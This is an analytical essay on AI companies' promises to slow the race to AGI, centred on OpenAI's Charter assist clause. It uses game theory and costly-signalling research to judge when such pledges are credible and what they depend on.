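# Conditional commitments between AI companies: OpenAI's assist clause and other promises meant to slow a race

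## Why a company would promise to hold back

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This assist clause is an odd promise for a company to make, since it commits OpenAI to helping a competitor that is about to win. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project. The race that the clause was meant to slow continues, and other promises now address it.

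OpenAI explained in the same passage that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. Suppose two companies are building similar systems and only one spends an extra three months on testing. The other releases first and takes the customers and the investors. Each company can see this coming, so each has a reason to cut its testing before the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested for longer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which rivals have cut so much that even the winner barely benefits from winning.

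It is harder to establish how far competition has led real companies to cut back on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other industries, because direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. It also noted an incentive to be careful, since a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust. People inside the companies are more certain about the pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

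### From states to companies

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is about states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. It describes a dilemma in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size threatened every other country with a coast, whatever Britain intended.

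The Charter contains the same trap a few lines below the assist clause, where OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effects. A company that reasons this way builds stronger models to have a say over safety, and its rivals speed up in response. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's own strategy, which works best for a company in the lead, "also accelerates the field".

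Unlike states, companies can be subject to the same government. A court can enforce a contract between two American companies, and Congress could bind both at once, which would remove much of the fear that one will cheat. In an Axios article that Ya Libnan ran as *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei said that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. The article reported no new laws eleven weeks after his first call for a slowdown. Existing law may also keep companies from making such contracts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

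Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to a policy. A company can bind its current and future leaders by signing a contract, but not by publishing a list of principles, which the next management can replace.

Rival companies can also share owners. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains little when one takes business from the other and loses both investments if a disaster ruins both companies, so that investor ought to want both to slow down. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), makes it easier to hold shares in rivals, but it does not show that any shareholder has pressed for restraint. The limited reporting available suggests the opposite. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives among the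 obstacles to a slowdown.

Unlike officers in hostile armies, staff also move between AI companies. They take with them some knowledge of how their former employer really behaves, which should make a breach harder to hide. Recruits can also put pressure on the companies they turn down. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice, and that the companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company, however. The employees' statement of July 2026 is firmer evidence that staff at different companies can act together, since its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Thinking Machines.

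### Two small games

Whether a promise can stop a race depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. In an example with illustrative numbers, two companies each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a company that holds back alone gets 0. The payoff for racing alone determines which of two well-known games they are playing.

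| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 in the Stag Hunt, 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but lose the stag if one of them runs after a rabbit. Suppose two companies face a similar choice, in which each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* then has an expected payoff of 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when *p* exceeds 2/3. At 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the company races. At 70 per cent, the figures are 2.8 and 2.7, so it holds back.

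In this game, neither company wants to race, and each does so only because it fears the other will. Each lacks reassurance that the other won't exploit its restraint. A promise to hold back is enough to end the race if the other company believes it. If company B believes company A's promise, B's best reply is to hold back too. A can predict this, so it has no reason to break its word.

It is hard to get B to believe the promise. A company that secretly plans to race also gains when its rival holds back, because it then gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. B knows that such a company would therefore make the same promise.

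Now let racing against a restrained rival pay 5. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and this beats 4*p* at every probability. The margin is 2 − *p*, which never falls below 1. Even a company that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which, as Jervis put it, the players have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. Reassurance is useless here, at least if the companies play only once. (He notes that indefinite repetition changes the result.)

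A promise can still help in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it changes the payoffs. If each company agrees to forfeit 2 when it races while the other holds back, the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, and the companies are back in the Stag Hunt with its threshold of 2/3. If they instead agree to forfeit 2 whenever they race, racing pays 3 when the other holds back and 0 when it races. Restraint is then never the worse choice, but a company whose rival breaks the agreement has no profitable way to defend itself. A conditional promise is attractive because it limits the temptation to exploit a rival while leaving the company free to respond to one that races.

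If a company that held back alone got 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the Stag Hunt would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Under its Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach safe and beneficial AGI, and for a company that really felt this way, being overtaken would not be a total loss. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the assist clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as two ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Such a cap lowers the prize for winning. The investor with equal stakes in both companies gets a combined payoff of 8 from mutual restraint, 4 from mutual racing, and 3 or 5 if only one company races, and so prefers mutual restraint in either game.

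### Which game the companies are in

Companies have a reason to hold back because they care about absolute profits as well as their position relative to rivals, and a disaster could end those profits for everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It models the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that each side cares about its capability relative to the other's, so anyone who pauses alone loses ground. But that model is about competing economies and their security, rather than companies.

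*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the better of the two technologies gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is in the model. If the effective hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, because both firms earn more by racing. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. In between, both are equilibria.

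The middle range has the structure of the Stag Hunt. In one of their examples, where safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, this range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to a hazard of 1. With the hazard at 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead, both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But if the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race.

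*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses even bleaker payoffs. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so neither side would want even mutual restraint. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything, and safety becomes the better joint policy only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Together, these results suggest that people disagree about whether promises can work partly because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A company that thinks disaster unlikely will see little point in a promise that a more worried rival considers essential.

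*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (*American Political Science Review*, 1983) raised a more general objection, that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. They also leave out things that matter between AI companies, including secrecy. A table of payoffs assumes that each side eventually learns what the other did, but companies keep their newest models to themselves. When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms hide new capabilities for a time, restraint at intermediate risk survived only if the delay was short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can react. Jervis recommended inspection for the same reason. He also recommended splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that nobody loses much at any one step.

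The table also treats the companies as equals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's call to slow the race came from the company that was winning it. If every company stopped where it was, the leader would keep its lead, so rivals have good reason to be suspicious of such an offer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader loses its advantage by holding back, because it waits while the follower catches up. The experiment's main result, stated in its title, is that falling behind is what drives players to unsafe choices, and the assist clause applies to a company that has fallen behind.

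### What a promise depends on

Promises to hold back differ most in their trigger, the condition that must hold before the promise requires action. Some have no trigger. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, which Amodei described as a unilateral step. OpenAI then made the same commitment. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Still, a company can let inspectors in without losing much speed. An unconditional promise to slow down would be far riskier, because the company would end up with the 0 in the table if its rivals raced on.

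An if-then commitment depends on the capabilities of the company's own models, not on what rivals do. If a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Companies publish these rules in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes the same form for the whole industry. In Ya Libnan's summary, laboratories would prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

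The assist clause applies when another project is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, regardless of how capable or well guarded OpenAI's own models are.

Other promises depend on a rival's conduct. In a reciprocal commitment, a company promises to hold back if named rivals, or enough of them, do the same. Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits to the pace of AI would be a reciprocal commitment if the companies adopted it. An escape clause lets a company relax its own safety rules if its rivals do not keep comparable ones. One strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model combines the two, with each firm holding back as long as the other has done so and racing forever after any breach. A firm facing such an opponent cannot collect the payoff of 5 for long if the opponent notices the breach quickly.

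Companies' documents also contain sentences that resemble promises but aren't, and OpenAI's Charter has several. Its statement that OpenAI expects to publish less of its research in future is a forecast. If OpenAI had kept publishing as before, it would have been mistaken, but it wouldn't have broken its word. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is a value statement. It names no particular act, so nobody could point to a day when OpenAI failed to perform it. A contract has a second party that can go to court, and the Charter mentions contracts only as something for later, in the "case-by-case agreements" that were to settle how the assist clause would work.

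Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This may be a promise or a prediction about what he would do. Outsiders cannot observe the trigger, because it is a belief inside the company. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice the danger and then stop.

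## What makes a promise believable to a rival

A company that plans to race can promise restraint as easily as one that plans to hold back, so a rival has no reason to trust the words alone. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage expects this kind of distrust to make companies cut corners on safety, for fear that others will take advantage of them. Since about 1970, political scientists and economists have studied what besides words could make a promise believable.

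### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), before he wrote about the security dilemma. The book examines how states get others to form a desired picture of them, true or false, and distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic note. A deceiver can send one as easily as an honest party can, and faces consequences only later, when others discover the lie. An index is a statement or act that observers believe is evidence in itself, because they think it depends on the actor's real capabilities or intentions. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a survey of his work, describes indices as impossible to fake because doing so would require too great a sacrifice or because they are too much a part of what the actor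 is.

An AI company's blog post promising a slower pace is a signal, while its chip orders are an index, because it has to obtain chips to train larger models.

Jervis warned that indices can mislead too. An observer may be wrong about what intention an act reveals. Even if the observer is right, the link may hold only until the actor learns what others are watching, because the actor then has a reason to change that one thing and nothing else. Regulators once used exhaust readings from a laboratory test as an index of what a car emitted on the road. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. Brundage cites the scandal to show how hard it is to verify claims even about technologies much narrower than AI. He also imagines an AI lab that deceptively chooses which model to show to outside auditors. A company could likewise rent chips through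 a partner so that its own orders looked modest.

An index tends to lose its value once everyone knows about it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the same worry about AI developers. It examines how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts as people respond to perverse incentives. Safety frameworks may have lost value as signals in this way. When few companies had published one, publishing one set a company apart. Now that the main rivals have them too, having one reveals little about a company.

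Jervis saw that governments send and study signals all the time, even though signals are easy to fake. He thought President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, were easy to make and of little military use. Reputation explains part of this behavior. A state that will need others to believe it next year has a reason to keep its word this year. AI companies have a similar reason, because they deal with the same regulators, customers and rivals year after year. But that reason weakens towards the end of a race, when the assist clause would apply, because a company that expects AGI to settle the competition for good has little use for a reputation afterwards.

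### The argument from cost

The idea that an act is believable if a liar would lose more than they gained by it comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. Education adds nothing to what they produce, but a level *y* of education costs the less able *y* and the able only *y*/2.

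Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, so he is better off not studying and taking 1. An able worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75, or 1.25, so he studies. The employer's belief that educated workers are able is then correct, and the employer keeps it. Any required level between 1 and 2 has the same result.

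Spence's critical assumption is that education costs more for less able workers. If it cost both groups the same, both would study or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree. Signalling can also be wasteful. If the two groups are equal in size and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than either group keeps when the able workers study to set themselves apart. A careful AI company that has to pay to prove its care is in a similar position to the able worker.

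Spence took the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis, as he acknowledged in a footnote, but used them differently. For Spence, an index is a characteristic a person cannot change, such as age, and a signal is one they can change, often at a cost. By Jervis's definitions, a degree that employers trust because of what it cost would be closer to an index. The phrase "costly signal" therefore combines Jervis's word with Spence's argument.

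Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the argument to states and distinguished two ways leaders can make their commitments believable. A leader who ties hands makes it harder to back down later, usually by taking a public position that voters will punish them for abandoning. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not seem to apply in every real case.

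Tying its hands appeals to a company because it faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. But a company that had committed to an unconditional pause would have to stay paused while a rival overtook it, or accept the penalty for resuming. Adding conditions to the promise reduces that risk, but also gives the company more room to argue that the promise doesn't apply.

### Reassuring a rival

The leaders in Fearon's model want others to believe they are ready to fight. A company that promises restraint wants its rival to believe it is harmless, so it has to act differently. Andrew Kydd developed the theory of reassurance most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state has Stag Hunt payoffs and would rather cooperate than exploit a partner, while an untrustworthy state has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Neither side can see the other's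 payoffs, and each cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other is trustworthy. A state can build that confidence by making a concession that leaves it open to exploitation. The concession must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would take the risk.

Even an untrustworthy state will cooperate on a very small step if it can cheat on a bigger one later, so Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small steps has limits. The same problem applies to the psychologist Charles Osgood's plan for graduated concessions between the superpowers.

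An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to find the right act. Company B wants its rival, company A, to believe that B will hold back. That belief is worth 5 to B if B is trustworthy, and 8 if B plans to race, because B can then overtake a company that has slowed down. The payoffs in the earlier table have the same order. A rival's restraint adds 2 to the payoff of a company that also holds back, and 3 to the payoff of a racer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At first, A thinks B is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be planning to race. A will hold back if it becomes more than 2/3 confident that B is trustworthy, which is the threshold in the Stag Hunt.

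Company A starts with a 0.5 probability that B is trustworthy rather than a racer, and updates it using Bayes' rule when B acts. If a trustworthy company would take that action with probability *t*, and a racer with probability *r*, the new probability that B is trustworthy is 0.5*t* / (0.5*t* + 0.5*r*).

If a pledge requires no sacrifice from either type, both make it. With *t* and *r* both at 1, A's probability is still 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so A learns nothing from the pledge and keeps racing.

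Now suppose B burns 6 in public. If A accepted this as proof of good faith, a trustworthy B would end up with 5 − 6 = −1 and a racer with 8 − 6 = 2, so only the racer would do it. With *t* at 0 and *r* at 1, A's probability that B is trustworthy falls to 0. A should therefore take the burning as a sign that B is a racer, and once it does, the racer has no reason to burn anything either. Both types would be willing to burn any amount below 5, only the racer would burn between 5 and 8, and neither would burn more than 8. So no amount can single out a trustworthy B as long as a racer gains more from trust than a trustworthy company does.

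B could instead give an outside body the power to stop its releases. This would lower a trustworthy B's payoff by 2, through delays and exposure of its trade secrets. It would lower a racer's payoff by 9, because the outside body would block the release its plan depends on. A trustworthy B would still gain 5 − 2 = 3, so it accepts, but a racer would end up with 8 − 9 = −1, so it refuses. That makes *t* 1 and *r* 0. A's probability therefore rises to 1 if B accepts, and A holds back, but falls to 0 if B refuses.

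The arrangement works only if the outsider is likely enough to catch and stop a racer. Suppose the racer's loss of 9 comes entirely from the blocked release. If the outsider would succeed only half the time, the expected loss is 4.5, and the racer accepts the arrangement along with everyone else. With these numbers, the outsider has to succeed more than eight times in nine to keep a racer from accepting.

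### What the observer already believes

Few real acts separate trustworthy companies from racers completely, so two rivals can reason correctly about the same act and respond in opposite ways if they trusted the company to different degrees beforehand. For example, nine in ten trustworthy companies might accept an outsider with the power to stop releases, but so might two in ten racers, hoping to fool the outsider. If A starts with a 0.5 probability that B is trustworthy, B's acceptance raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and A still holds back. If A started at 0.1, the same act raises the probability only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one in three, and A keeps racing.

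In *Signaling and Perception*, Jervis (2002) went further and argued that an observer's prior beliefs decide how it interprets an act, however much the actor gives up by doing it. The calculation above assumes that A knows how much each type of company would lose under the arrangement, but A has only a theory about this. If A suspects that B chose the outsider because it is friendly, A will expect racers to accept it as readily as anyone else. Then *t* equals *r*, and A's estimate does not change. Jervis had earlier argued that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, and most evidence about a competitor's plans is ambiguous.

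*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals drove opinions further apart, because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. If AI companies react in the same way, a costly pledge will be most persuasive to those that were hardly worried in the first place.

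People within a company may also view a rival differently. Yarhi-Milo proposes that perceptual biases and organisational interests shape which indicators observers find credible, and predicts that a state's political leaders and intelligence services will favour different ones. In an AI company, the chief executive might rely on a conversation with the rival's founder, while the engineers look at how many data centres the rival is building.

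### Four ways to pay

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later. With tied hands, it bears a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identified the two missing combinations. The sender bears installment costs later, whether or not it keeps its word. It bears reducible costs immediately, but can offset them by keeping its word.

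In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

CSET lists public commitments to test and evaluate models under tying hands. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate also belongs in this category, since anyone could have held a breach against the company. But the pledge was part of a policy that Anthropic could rewrite, and the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

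Publishing a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks, involves sunk costs. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Whatever Anthropic did afterwards, it could not recover the money it had spent on the testing and writing. But a company that planned to race could also pay for a long report, so the spending is weak evidence to rivals that Anthropic would hold back.

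Keeping that model from general release is an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible sales for as long as it did so. The CSET report puts Anthropic's earlier delay of its chatbot Claude in the same category. Anthropic said it held the model back because of its skill at cyberattacks, and it gave selected partners access first so that they could strengthen their defences. It may not have been thinking of its rivals, but they can still learn from its choice, just as an employer can learn from the choice of Spence's students whether or not they mean to signal anything. The weakness of installment costs is that the sender can stop incurring them, and Quek notes that a sender who might do so may need to tie its hands as well.

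Quek compares reducible costs to packing your bags before threatening to move out. Packing is a nuisance, but it makes leaving easier and so makes the threat more believable. He uses the idea to explain the gestures that puzzled Jervis, such as Kennedy's civil defence programme, which would not have helped American troops in Berlin but would have reduced the harm a war would do to Americans at home. CSET's examples for AI include investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A later agreement, which Anthropic (2025) described to Congress, also fits. Since August 2024 it has allowed a US government body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the company's models before and after release. Anthropic credited the agreement with enabling research on how to evaluate and reduce national security risks. Anthropic cannot get back the staff time, but the research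 should make it easier to keep a promise to test and safeguard later models.

Most real acts belong in more than one category. Slantchev made this point about military moves, which cost money whatever happens and also make it harder to back down. Anthropic's testing agreement likewise has continuing costs. The categories don't show whether an act burdens a racer more than an honest company, and the result of the numerical example depended entirely on that difference. CSET's definition of a costly signal also omits the difference. The definition refers to the penalty a sender faces for backing down, which describes tied hands better than sunk costs.

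Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 under one of the mechanisms. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
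|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk costs** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment costs** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible costs** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low level, only reducible costs made the threat more credible than a threat with no cost. Quek links the failure of the other three kinds to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Even a high installment cost did not make the threat significantly more credible than one with no cost, perhaps because people discount future costs. Ratings are safer to compare within a row than between rows, because they differ between rows by more than a point even when the cost is 0 and only the wording varies.

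If the pattern holds for companies, a small sacrifice may earn no trust, and a long series of forgone sales may earn less than its total cost would suggest. But the participants were judging a threat of war, not an offer of restraint, and Quek told them exactly what the threat cost, whereas a rival company has to estimate the cost for itself.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether costly signals work even for threats. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged a state's resolve. In Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), participants played against each other. Players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give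 way. The results may differ because people will call a signal impressive in a survey and still not act on it when they have something to lose.

### Who can punish a company

Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a breach. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the punishment voters impose on a leader who backs down. In the usual experiment, some participants read about a leader who made a threat and then backed down, while others read about a leader who stayed out of the dispute. Michael Tomz ran a well-known version in 2007 and found that people disapproved more of the leader who had backed down. The historical evidence is weaker. Quek quotes Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

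These results may well not carry over to companies. The experimenter tells participants that the leader broke his word, but a company's audience may never find out about a broken promise, or may hear of it from the company itself, along with its reasons. Voters also gain little from an empty threat, while many of the people with power over a company would profit if it broke a promise to slow down. The experiments are decent evidence that people dislike inconsistency, but they don't show that investors or customers would give anything up to punish it.

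Staff are probably the closest thing a company has to voters. They can see what happens inside, they are hard to replace, and a competitor will usually hire them if they leave. But many own shares and gain if the company moves faster, and those who resign in protest lose their influence over it.

Such a breach does customers little harm and may get them a better model sooner. A large customer may even punish a company for restraint. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a national security directive of 5 June that instructed US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive concerns limits on use rather than the pace of development, but it shows a government using its purchasing power against a company's self-imposed rules.

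Investors can punish a company for breaking a promise by selling their shares or pressing for new managers. Those who own stakes in several AI companies might want to do so, but most others would benefit from the breach. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq about nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. Some investors may have objected to the change, but any objections did not prevent the listing.

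A court can act only if someone has a legal claim, and a rival that slowed down because it trusted a published principle would usually have no contract to sue on. If competition law allowed it, the two companies could sign a contract requiring a payment from whichever raced first. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over misleading statements, but their claim would be for the money they lost and would not restore the safety work.

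Regulators could do more than any of these groups, but American policy has so far relied largely on voluntary cooperation. According to Chatham House, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. A company could promise to take part and then back out without breaking the law, though it might embarrass itself.

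The rival can also punish a breach by racing. It has the strongest motive to do so, but it has to discover the breach in time. Once it races, both companies have lost the restraint the promise was meant to secure.

### Four questions to ask of any pledge

Outsiders can tell whether a pledge has been triggered if it applies when a model reaches a certain score on a published test, but not if it applies when the managers become worried. Brundage explains that companies are reluctant to show more because the evidence that would convince outsiders may also expose intellectual property, private data or security weaknesses. He suggests using neutral auditors to confirm a claim without releasing all the evidence behind it, and rewarding whistleblowers who report false claims. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites have managed a similar compromise between rival states. Writing before the 2024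 American election, he judged that no pre-release testing of AI models had come close to the standard he had in mind.

A promise is more believable to a rival if the company that made it would suffer for breaking it. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the breach, have a way to hurt the company and want to use it. Money that a third party holds and pays out after a breach would meet this condition. A policy on the company's own website usually would not, because the company can change the policy before acting against it.

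It also matters whether a pledge would burden a company that plans to race more than an honest one. A large donation to charity proves nothing by this test, because it costs both the same. A pledge to let an outsider stop a release passes if the outsider is competent and independent. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 meet the test only in part. Access like an employee's would make it harder to hide a plan to race, but it would not by itself let the evaluators stop one.

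A promise to assist a rival with staff and computing power is not very believable if the promiser may lack the authority or permission to transfer them. An honest chief executive may lose the job before the promise is triggered, or the board may refuse to go along. The government may also have its own plans for the technology. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, reportedly because the US government asked it to, and a government that can influence who gets a model might also object to a company handing its work to a competitor.

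## What OpenAI's assist clause says and when it applies

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The company said the document came out of two years' work on strategy and expected it to guide the company for as long as AGI took to develop. TIME reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei wrote most of the text while he was OpenAI's vice president for research. He later left to co-found Anthropic, which he now runs and which the assist clause might one day oblige OpenAI to help.

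Amodei seems to have cared about the clause more than anything else in the Charter. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the notes show that Amodei argued for the clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman agrees to the demand, and Amodei then discovers that the deal lets Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. The clause is only two sentences long, so he evidently thought the rest of the Charter meant little without it. But this is a competitor's account, and Altman says he does not remember the confrontation that followed.

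In the assist clause, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

### Reading the terms

The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether the clause's trigger has been met, so OpenAI itself judges whether it has to stop competing. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it put the nonprofit's board in control and let only members without a financial stake vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission (OpenAI, 2019). Helping a rival at the investors' expense would be such a conflict. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled the for-profit company since October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*), so the Foundation's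 board would presumably decide now.

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". The obvious standard is the rest of the document, in which OpenAI promises to use AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid concentrating power unduly and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. Evidence about a rival would include who controls it, what its safety framework requires and whether it has followed that framework in the past. People could still interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic's legal form lets its board put safety ahead of profit, which counts in the company's favour. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep racing could cite that instead.

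The typical trigger improves on "comes close" by giving a probability, so two people who disagree can at least compare numbers. But later events cannot show that a single forecast of 55 per cent was wrong, because it also allowed a 45 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive. To make a good forecast, OpenAI would also need to know about the rival's unreleased models, computing power and research plans, all of which the rival has reason to hide. "Success" presumably means building AGI, which the Charter defines but provides no test for.

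Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, as Willison recounts, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI had been achieved. The assist clause has to rely on a forecast instead, because helping a competitor after it has built AGI would be too late to prevent a race. OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger for the assist clause "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it could insist on an 80 per cent chance within one year without contradicting the text.

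"Before we do" could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is still far away, or that the rival is likely to finish first. If both companies are close, the first reading depends on which one got close first, and the second on which is now ahead. OpenAI would decide this too, and it knows far more about its own progress than about anyone else's.

"Stop competing" has become harder to interpret as OpenAI has grown. In March 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees in its new for-profit arm and said it was focusing exclusively on new AI technologies, not commercial products. For a laboratory like that, "stop competing" meant to stop trying to build AGI first. A company with products could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones. If OpenAI did this, the leading project would lose some customers to it but would no longer have to worry about being overtaken. Since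 the clause is meant to leave time for safety precautions, stopping training matters more than stopping sales. Outsiders could partly check whether OpenAI had stopped training from what it releases, and inspectors could check the rest from how it uses its chips.

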